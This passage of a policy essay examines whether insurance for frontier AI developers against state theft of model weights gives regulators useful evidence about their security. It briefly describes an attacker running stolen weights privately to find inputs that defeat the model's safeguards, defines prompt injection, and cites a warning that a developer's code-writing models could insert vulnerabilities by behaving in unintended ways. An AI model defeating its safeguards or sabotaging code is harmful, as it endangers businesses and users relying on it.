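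Other insurers expressly cover some AI losses. Munich Re insures AI developers and users against problems such as underperforming models, bias and harmful content. AXA XL has added cover for companies that build their own AI applications, including for poisoned training data and breaches of the European Union's AI Act. None of these losses is the theft of a finished model. Coalition's added cover for security failures involving AI comes closest, but a cyber policy should already treat a break-in at a developer as a security failure.

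The specialist AI insurers offer fairly low limits. Leung and colleagues list $25 million for Armilla and $50 million for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Such policies could be useful to a business that runs a customer service chatbot, but they would be small for a developer whose weights a state had stolen, even if they covered theft.

The largest group of insurers has policies that neither mention AI losses nor exclude them. RAND identified this group by elimination. A client can reasonably expect payment if a loss fits the general wording, but it is more likely to end up in a dispute. The lack of AI wording matters less for stolen weights, because a break-in counts as one whether or not the policy mentions AI. The developer's main obstacle is the older exclusion for the value of trade secrets.

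RAND's findings are a better guide to the cover most companies have than Leung and colleagues' figures, which appear to show broader cover. Of the 461 combinations of threat and product on which Leung and colleagues found any public position, 52.7% offered cover, 27.5% were silent and 19.7% were exclusions. But 14 of their 26 items were products that insurers advertise for AI, and they counted a threat as covered if it was advertised as covered. They acknowledge that policy wording would give a lower figure for cover.

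Insurers also may not be offering cover where most of the harm is. A companion paper to Leung's compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, though none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public reports miss many incidents, and drift is less newsworthy than deepfake fraud. Still, the fact that a product exists is weak evidence that insurers have much experience of the loss it covers.

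Underwriters can also learn little from the records RAND used about how often spies copy model weights or how much those thefts cost. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 60% concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 84% involved misinformation and deepfakes.

CSIS describes insurers as regulating AI "by withdrawal". It cites a 2025 Geneva Association assessment in which generative AI failed three of nine tests of insurability and came under strain on five more. That assessment concerns the technology's general use, so it does not show that insurers could not cover a theft of model weights up to a fixed limit.

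CyberCube has been more cautious about saying who covers what. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes a grid the company published of six kinds of AI event against 11 kinds of policy, with every square left blank for each insurer to fill in according to its own policies. CyberCube also warned that a company may be able to claim on its liability insurance if its use of AI harms other people, but may have no cover if it harms only itself. Similarly, when a developer's weights are stolen, insurers are readier to pay other people's claims than to replace the developer's lost advantage.

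A theft of weights could still lead to liability claims over the model's outputs. A state could run the stolen model on its own computers and look for inputs that reliably defeat the model's safeguards, without the developer seeing any of the attempts. It could then use those inputs against every business that runs the same model. RAND lists attacks that work on many AI systems at once as a source of accumulation risk. The developer might file the first claim in 2028, and its customers might file hundreds more in 2029 under different policies. Their insurers might have no evidence that the claims had a common origin.

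### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

Little is publicly known about frontier developers' insurance, and most of what is known concerns copyright lawsuits. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Dey, summarizing the story for Reuters, writes that one source put the figure significantly lower, but that all the sources agreed the cover was far too small for the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI and its broker, Aon, did not immediately respond.

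The report does not show that OpenAI has $300 million of cover against the theft of weights. Insurance for "emerging AI risks" could cover only liability for what OpenAI's models produce or how it trained them. OpenAI may have a separate cyber policy with a different limit, and the exclusions in that policy would determine whether it paid for stolen weights.

Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the newspaper that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models. Leung and colleagues report that he also told it insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company, but could not easily price a mistake by an AI provider that causes losses at many of its customers at once. The developer's own losses from a theft are of the first kind, so his remarks are better evidence about the limits of liability cover than about whether insurers could afford to cover stolen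 weights.

Anthropic has faced a claim larger than the available insurance. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had used in training, five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover. Sellers reports that insurance did not cover the full settlement, and the *Financial Times* had earlier reported that Anthropic was using some of its own money. Sellers also reports that the cost of insuring Anthropic's directors and officers is rising.

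Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26 for its planned share sale, contains a much broader warning, quoted by Nolan, that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover the harm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) summarizes the concern as one about insurers' "capacity or expertise".

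Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. It also covers catastrophic incidents in general. The stolen model's attack on hospitals might be catastrophic, but the theft alone probably would not be, at least in the sense of costing more than insurers could pay. The mention of expertise is more relevant to theft, because insurers' main difficulty there is judging the defenses around the weights.

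Anthropic also warns that its models, which write a large and growing share of its code, could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems if they behaved in ways the company did not intend. An underwriter used to asking how a company supervises its employees would have to ask how it supervises its models, and would have no claims history to help interpret the answer.

Anthropic may be too rich to need much insurance against theft. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, about eight times the cyber premiums expected worldwide in 2026. A $300 million insurance payout would add less than a quarter of 1% to that. Anthropic could easily pay for the $40 million investigation in this case itself, but it might still buy cyber cover because customers' contracts require it or because it wants the insurer's response team.

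The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed setting aside investors' money in a captive, an insurer that it would own. Fenwick explains that a captive can cover losses that commercial policies exclude. A captive could therefore promise OpenAI $2 billion for stolen weights, with no exclusion for state attacks and no dispute over the value of trade secrets. OpenAI could then truthfully say that it was insured against the theft, but the payout would be its own money unless a reinsurer had agreed to take some of the risk.

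## What would a developer's insurance tell a regulator, and could it tell more?

A regulator might hear that a frontier developer has cyber insurance, that it pays $2 million a year for a limit of $200 million, or that an insurer has turned it down. Each of these facts depends partly on the developer's security, but for an ordinary cyber policy, other factors usually matter more, such as what customers demand and how hard insurers are competing.

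### Four separate signals

| Signal | How security could affect it | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover: the developer has a policy | Insurers turn away applicants without basic controls | Customers' contracts, competition between insurers, whether the developer could pay its own losses |
| Premium | Insurers may charge a safer client less | Revenue, industry, limit, retention, exclusions, competition, the cost of reinsurance |
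| Limit | Insurers may risk more on a client they trust | How much the developer wants to buy, how much capital insurers have, how many of them share the risk |
| Refusal | The insurer may have found a serious weakness | A decision to avoid AI companies in general, sanctions, a disagreement about price |

A regulator can learn very little from the fact that a developer has a policy. Trout notes that a developer can hardly sell to large businesses without cyber and general liability insurance, so almost any developer with such customers will have bought some. The broker IOA reports that companies with solid basic security have little difficulty getting the limits they need. A policy is therefore reasonable evidence that a developer has the basic controls. A developer without one may be careless, or rich enough not to need it.

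Although the premium looks more precise, it may depend more on the developer's size or industry than on its security. According to Trout, cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit each year, or $100,000 to $1 million for a $200 million limit. A $2 million premium would be well above that range, and a regulator might conclude that the insurer is worried about the developer's security. But Trout adds that very large or complex clients sometimes pay ten times the usual rate. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that most cyber premiums depend on the client's revenue or industry because insurers have no good way of measuring its security.

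As with war cover, premiums can jump when nothing about the client has changed. After the September 11 attacks, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

A large limit is slightly better evidence that somebody looked closely at the developer. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get much more attention from insurers. But 20 insurers could each provide $10 million of a $200 million limit, so none would have $100 million at stake. A regulator would need to know how much each insurer could lose after reinsurance, and which insurers had inspected the developer.

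An insurer can refuse coverage for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2012, according to CSIS, the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude oil, regardless of the ships' condition. AI companies could likewise be refused coverage for commercial reasons. In 2026 more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. If an insurer avoids every AI developer, its refusal gives a regulator no information about any particular one.

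A refusal would mean much more if the insurer covered other frontier developers and turned this one down after inspecting it. But the regulator would probably never hear about such a refusal, because the developer's broker would approach another insurer. A law could require developers to report refusals and the reasons given.

### Prices fell while losses rose

The latest American market figures show why a falling premium is poor evidence of improving security. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) summarizes the 2026 edition of the yearly cyber insurance report from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators. The loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums, rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. Yet in the first quarter of 2026, American cyber insurance prices fell for the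 eighth quarter in a row.

The figures for large companies are the most relevant to frontier developers. Hinton reports that clients of the insurer Chubb with revenue of at least $1 billion made about 10 claims per 100 policies, down from 15, but their average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. Multiplying the two gives an average claims cost of about $440,000 per policy, up from $330,000. If a developer of that size paid less for insurance this year than last, competition among insurers is the most likely explanation.

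During the ransomware surge, insurers raised prices almost immediately. Christopher Graham of AM Best, which rates insurers, told Reinsurance News that this time the loss ratio was rising while price cuts were "even accelerating". The insurers and brokers Dyson interviewed in July 2026 still thought prices covered the risk. They may be right, since Trout puts the usual target loss ratio between 40% and 60%.

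But even a healthy loss ratio would not show that insurers can tell safe clients from unsafe ones. Suppose an insurer charges each of two clients $100,000. The careful one costs it $20,000 in claims on average and the careless one $86,000, so its loss ratio is $106,000 ÷ $200,000, or 53%. If it had known which client was which, it could have charged the careful one about $38,000 and the careless one about $162,000 and had the same loss ratio. Trout, who thinks cyber insurers have priced their total losses fairly well, accepts that this is little evidence of how accurately they price individual clients.

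Loss ratios also miss most espionage. Trout notes that the SolarWinds operation of 2020 was largely uninsured, despite its importance to national security.

Loss ratios vary widely between insurers. In 2025 Berkshire Hathaway's was 88%, At-Bay's 73%, Beazley's 16% and Starr's less than 4%. Luck can explain a lot of the difference in a single year, and insurers sell to different kinds of company, so these figures don't show that Starr and Beazley are much better judges of security. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that Beazley moved a block of business from an offshore company to the United States in 2025. If many of those policies were recent, some of the claims on them may not have arrived yet.

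The broker Lockton, in *Pricing stabilizing, innovating accelerating*, finds that insurers increasingly distinguish between clients by the strength of their security controls, and expects companies with inadequate controls to pay more. If so, a regulator could learn something about companies' security by comparing what similar ones pay in the same month. That would be difficult with frontier developers, because there are only a handful and they differ in size, products and contracts.

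### What outsiders cannot see

A regulator would often have to ask for the policy itself, since its exclusions determine whether the insurer has any money at stake in a state attack. Insurers' filings with American states are of limited help. In 2025, 72% of American cyber premiums went to surplus lines insurers, which specialize in risks that ordinary insurers avoid and generally do not have to file their policy forms and prices. A frontier developer's policy would probably also contain terms negotiated specifically for that developer.

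Developers have a good reason to keep some of this private. Trout discusses the worry that kidnap insurance encourages kidnappers. The same worry applies to ransomware, because criminals who know that a company is insured for up to $200 million know roughly how much to demand. A detailed account of the insurer's inspection would be even more useful to an attacker. Developers could still show the documents to a regulator in confidence.

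Captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, make the public figures less complete. According to *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*, AM Best has found that large companies are moving cyber risk into captives, and the NAIC's data do not show this. A developer that uses a captive can set its own premium, choose its own limit and approve its own application. The first three signals would then come from the company the regulator was trying to check.

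### How much should a policy change the regulator's mind?

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Call a developer "strong" if it could withstand a determined state attack and "weak" if it could not. Suppose the regulator initially thinks a particular developer has a 10% chance of being strong. Imagine 1,000 such developers, of which 100 are strong and 900 weak.

Insurers sell an ordinary cyber policy to 90% of the strong developers and 80% of the weak ones. So 90 strong developers and 720 weak ones have a policy, and the chance that an insured developer is strong is 90 ÷ 810, or about 11%. Knowing about the policy raises the regulator's estimate by about one percentage point, from 10%.

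Now suppose an insurer offers affirmative cover that expressly pays for theft by a state, and sells it only after a deep inspection. It accepts 60% of the strong developers and 10% of the weak ones. Of the 150 developers it accepts, 60 are strong, so a developer with this cover has a 40% chance of being strong.

| What the regulator learns | Strong developers | Weak developers | Chance that the developer is strong |
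|---|---|---|---|
| It has an ordinary policy | 90 | 720 | 11% |
| It has no ordinary policy | 10 | 180 | 5% |
| It has affirmative cover after a deep inspection | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| It does not have that cover | 40 | 810 | 5% |

Affirmative cover is better evidence of a developer's strength because a strong developer is six times as likely as a weak one to get it, but only 1.125 times as likely to get an ordinary policy. If the inspectors were less careful and accepted 30% of the weak developers, the chance that a developer with affirmative cover is strong would fall from 40% to 18%.

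At 40%, the developer is still more likely to be weak than strong. For the regulator to be 90% sure, the insurer could accept no more than six of the 900 weak developers while still accepting 60 of the strong ones. The starting estimate matters as much. If "strong" means able to withstand OC5, RAND's category for a state's highest-priority operations, a starting estimate of 10% may be far too high. If it were 1%, the affirmative cover would raise the chance to only about 6%.

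A second insurer would help if it inspected the developer separately. If both insurers accepted 60% of strong developers and 10% of weak ones, and their mistakes were independent, the second approval would raise the chance that the developer is strong from 40% to 80%. If the second insurer just followed the first, as syndicates at Lloyd's often do, the chance would stay at 40%.

Nobody knows the real acceptance rates, because measuring how many weak developers an insurer accepts would require knowing which ones were weak, and undetected thefts would hide the insurer's mistakes. The example does show that any proposal to make insurance more informative should make insurers less likely to approve a developer that a state could steal from.

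### Do insurers make their clients safer?

The proposals for AI draw on an older debate about whether insurers can do some of the work of regulators. The best-known case that they can is *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012). Its condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, argues that insurers know more than government agencies about which precautions work and have a stronger reason to find out. An insurer can offer a discount and let each client decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, while an agency has to decide whether to require it of everyone.

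Supporters can point to several successes. Weil describes how fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, because their own money was at risk and they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Insurers also created inspection systems for steam boilers. In more recent research that Trout reviews, insurance seems to have reduced leaks from underground storage tanks. An American study found that drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than others, and then became 30% safer still. This result is useful because it separates the effect of monitoring from the tendency of careful drivers to sign up for it.

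Nuclear power is the closest precedent for frontier AI, since insurers have few clients in both fields and an accident could be catastrophic. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool the industry formed after a 1957 law required reactor operators to carry insurance, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects power plants. Its findings feed into an "engineering rating factor" that can add a surcharge to the premium. According to Trout, the factor correlates with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private.

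The nuclear insurers may even have judged the risk of an accident better than the government's experts. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. When researchers looked at the accident record in 1992, the insurers' figure was closer. But the 1981 study came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which may have made insurers more pessimistic.

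Sceptics doubt that such successes are typical. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that supporters often use the wrong comparison. Suppose a company without insurance has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year. Once insured, it takes less care, and the chance rises to 8%. The insurer then inspects it and brings the chance down to 6%. The inspection helped, but the company is still more likely to have an accident than it was before it had insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz think that insurers mostly limit the extra risk that insurance itself creates.

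They also see a problem with competition, and Trout agrees that it exists. If an insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower price the next year and profit from the work. A monopoly like American Nuclear Insurers doesn't have this problem, but most cyber insurers do.

Schwarcz and Wolff apply the criticism to cyber insurance, citing weak questionnaires and pressure from brokers and clients for light checks. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums because they had not expected the increase. Insurers also supply lawyers to oversee investigations, and these lawyers sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, in case the victim is sued. Insurers can therefore fail to learn from their own claims. This would be especially harmful with model weights, because discovered thefts would be rare and each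 would provide valuable evidence.

Supporters reply that cyber insurers have improved security by requiring particular measures, regardless of what they charge for cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says they helped make multi-factor login standard, and S&P Global attributes part of their profits to the security requirements they enforce. CSIS says underwriters' demands largely determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like, but it also says the market matured without developing the means to verify clients' security.

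Cyber insurers probably persuaded many companies to adopt basic security controls, but remained poor at measuring how well each company used them. Wider adoption of those controls would help against criminals, but frontier developers presumably have them already.

The nuclear example is encouraging about inspection but less so about secret attacks. An attacker can look for weaknesses that inspectors missed and steal weights unnoticed, whereas a reactor accident involves no attacker and a meltdown would be noticed. Nuclear insurers can also learn from the reports of a government agency that inspects the same plants. An insurer covering weight theft might be able to use engineers and site visits as nuclear insurers do, but it would still lack a visible record of failures to learn from.

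Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that government would struggle too, because nearly all the expertise on frontier AI is inside the companies. This is a fair reply about how models behave, but it is less convincing about state attacks, because some of the people who know most about such attacks work for governments.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil wants the law to require frontier developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, keep monitoring it and continue cover only if the developer fixed problems. The developer would have to report big changes, such as a new frontier training run, and the insurer would then reassess the developer. The government would set the minimum coverage limit and make sure the insurer could pay, neither of which requires it to understand AI.

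Weil would add this to the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives that would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. Under his plan, the insurer could hire the same auditors, but they would answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong. The insurer would still rely on the auditors' judgement about security, but it would contribute an incentive to choose a strict auditor over a friendly one.

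That advantage does not automatically extend to model theft. A commentary for the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that insurance probably won't make developers pay for the harm they cause unless the law holds them liable for it. If a state steals a model and quietly uses it for its own research, there may be nobody to sue the developer, and a liability insurer would lose nothing. Congress could change this by imposing a fixed penalty on developers for any theft and requiring them to insure against that penalty. But a developer that owed a penalty for every theft it discovered would have less reason to look for thefts.

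Weil argues that protection against model theft also reduces losses that insurers do pay for. This is plausible for ordinary intrusions, where the same defences protect customers' data. The argument is weaker for an isolated network built only to stop a foreign government from stealing model weights. Weil also accepts that premiums will reflect little of the risk of extreme catastrophes, because an insurer cannot lose more than it owns. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. A regulator might learn more from those assessments than from the premium.

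Trout argues that the effect of an insurance requirement depends on its details. If the law required many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover and allowed broad exclusions, he expects that insurers would compete on price, do limited checks and wait to see what claims arrived. The biggest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. He prefers a rule that applies only to the few companies at the frontier. It would require about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, with no exclusions for them, and ban captives that insure only their owner.

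Insurers might not sell such a policy voluntarily. They told Trout that they could offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for roughly 6% to 10% of the limit a year, but supply would probably run out well above $500 million. At 10%, a $500 million policy would cost $50 million a year. That rate is at least 20 times the usual one for cyber insurance, although the policy would cover different risks.

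### Shared pools

Trout proposes a single specialized insurer. Developers could set up a mutual, an insurance company owned by its clients, or the government could make insurers form a joint underwriting association that shares the risk among them. Either would probably have a monopoly, so it could pay for research and inspections without rivals benefiting. It could also afford permanent staff who understood AI developers, as American Nuclear Insurers has for reactors.

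If the pool had to insure every developer, strong and weak developers alike would have a policy, so having one would not change the regulator's 10% estimate. The regulator would have to look instead at each developer's surcharge and the conditions the pool had imposed. If the pool could refuse developers, its approval would be informative, but a refusal might force a leading developer to stop work, so the pool would come under enormous pressure not to refuse.

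In a mutual, the members pay for each other's losses, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. Trout suggests that developers could lend the mutual engineers to help with inspections, as companies do in the nuclear industry. These engineers would know what state intrusions their own companies had seen, which is more than most underwriters know. But AI developers compete with each other in a way that most American nuclear utilities did not, so a developer might reasonably refuse to let a rival's engineer examine how it protects its weights.

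Neither kind of pool would know about methods that no developer had detected. Trout proposes that the insurer search systematically for new threats, perhaps with the government's help. For attacks by states, that help would probably be essential. The pool could then judge for itself how an attack described by officials would work against a particular developer, but it would have to rely on them to say which attacks were realistic.

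### A private standard for AI

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a standard called AIUC-1 and audits by outside firms. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. It is aimed at businesses that sell AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. It addresses risks including unauthorized actions by agents and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

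This resembles the early arrangement at Underwriters Laboratories, where testers answered to the insurers who would pay for fire damage. AIUC-1 could help a company decide whether to buy a customer service agent. It would be weak evidence about whether a state could steal a developer's model weights, because an agent can behave perfectly while someone copies the model it runs on. AIUC-1 was not designed to answer that question.

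AIUC could write a separate standard for weight security, presumably starting from RAND's security levels. Auditors would check whether a developer had the listed measures, and AIUC would rely on their findings. But the quality of the list would depend on how much AIUC knew about what states can do, and it would have to learn that from people with experience of intelligence work. Until it did, a certificate would show only that a developer had the listed measures, not that it could withstand a state attack.

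A regulator would also need to consider AIUC's independence if it insured frontier developers. *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round* (Gallin, 2025) reports that AIUC's investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. Such connections are common in a small field and bring expertise, but a regulator would want somebody else to insure Anthropic, or at least to check AIUC's assessment.

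### Tests that imitate state attackers

Banks already take tests that come closer to what a regulator of AI developers would need. The Bank of England started one such program, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Union now requires selected financial firms to take similar tests, usually every three years. Supervisors call this threat-led testing because it starts with the methods of real attackers.

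A threat intelligence company first works out who would want to attack the bank and how they operate. A second team then spends weeks or months using those methods against the systems the bank relies on every day. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its security staff react as they would to a real intrusion. Afterwards the testers explain what they did, and the bank agrees on a plan to fix the weaknesses. Supervisors monitor the process. The test is meant to find problems and normally has no pass mark.

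An AI developer could store a harmless file of the same size alongside its weights, protect it in the same way, and ask testers to copy it unnoticed. The result would be much easier to interpret than a questionnaire. The exercise would also test the whole chain of defences, including whether anybody responded to an alarm.

Suppose that 80% of strong developers and 30% of weak ones would keep the file safe. A developer that succeeded would have a 23% chance of being strong, up from 10% in the earlier example, and one that failed would have a 3% chance. Passing even a well-funded test would show little about OC5, because private testers work under restrictions that a state would ignore. They cannot threaten an engineer's family, secretly alter chips at a supplier or spend five years getting a spy hired.

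Private threat intelligence mainly covers operations that somebody has detected. To test a developer against undetected ones, the testers would need an intelligence agency to brief them or carry out the test itself. The agency might be reluctant to use its best techniques on a company whose staff could describe them to others. It might also classify the results, and then an underwriter without security clearance would learn only that the developer had done well or badly, so the insurer would rely almost entirely on the government's judgement.

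After the test, an insurer could still help by refusing to renew the policy until the developer had fixed the weaknesses, or by raising the retention if the work fell behind schedule. It might be stricter than a regulator worried about slowing down a national champion, provided the policy covered state attacks and left the insurer with a large enough share of the loss.

The tests could also measure how good insurers' inspectors are. If a test team found a way to copy the file, the regulator could send in an insurer's inspectors before the developer fixed the problem and see whether they approved the company. After enough trials, the regulator could estimate how often the insurer accepted developers with known weaknesses, instead of assuming 10%. The estimate would apply only to weaknesses that the test team could find.
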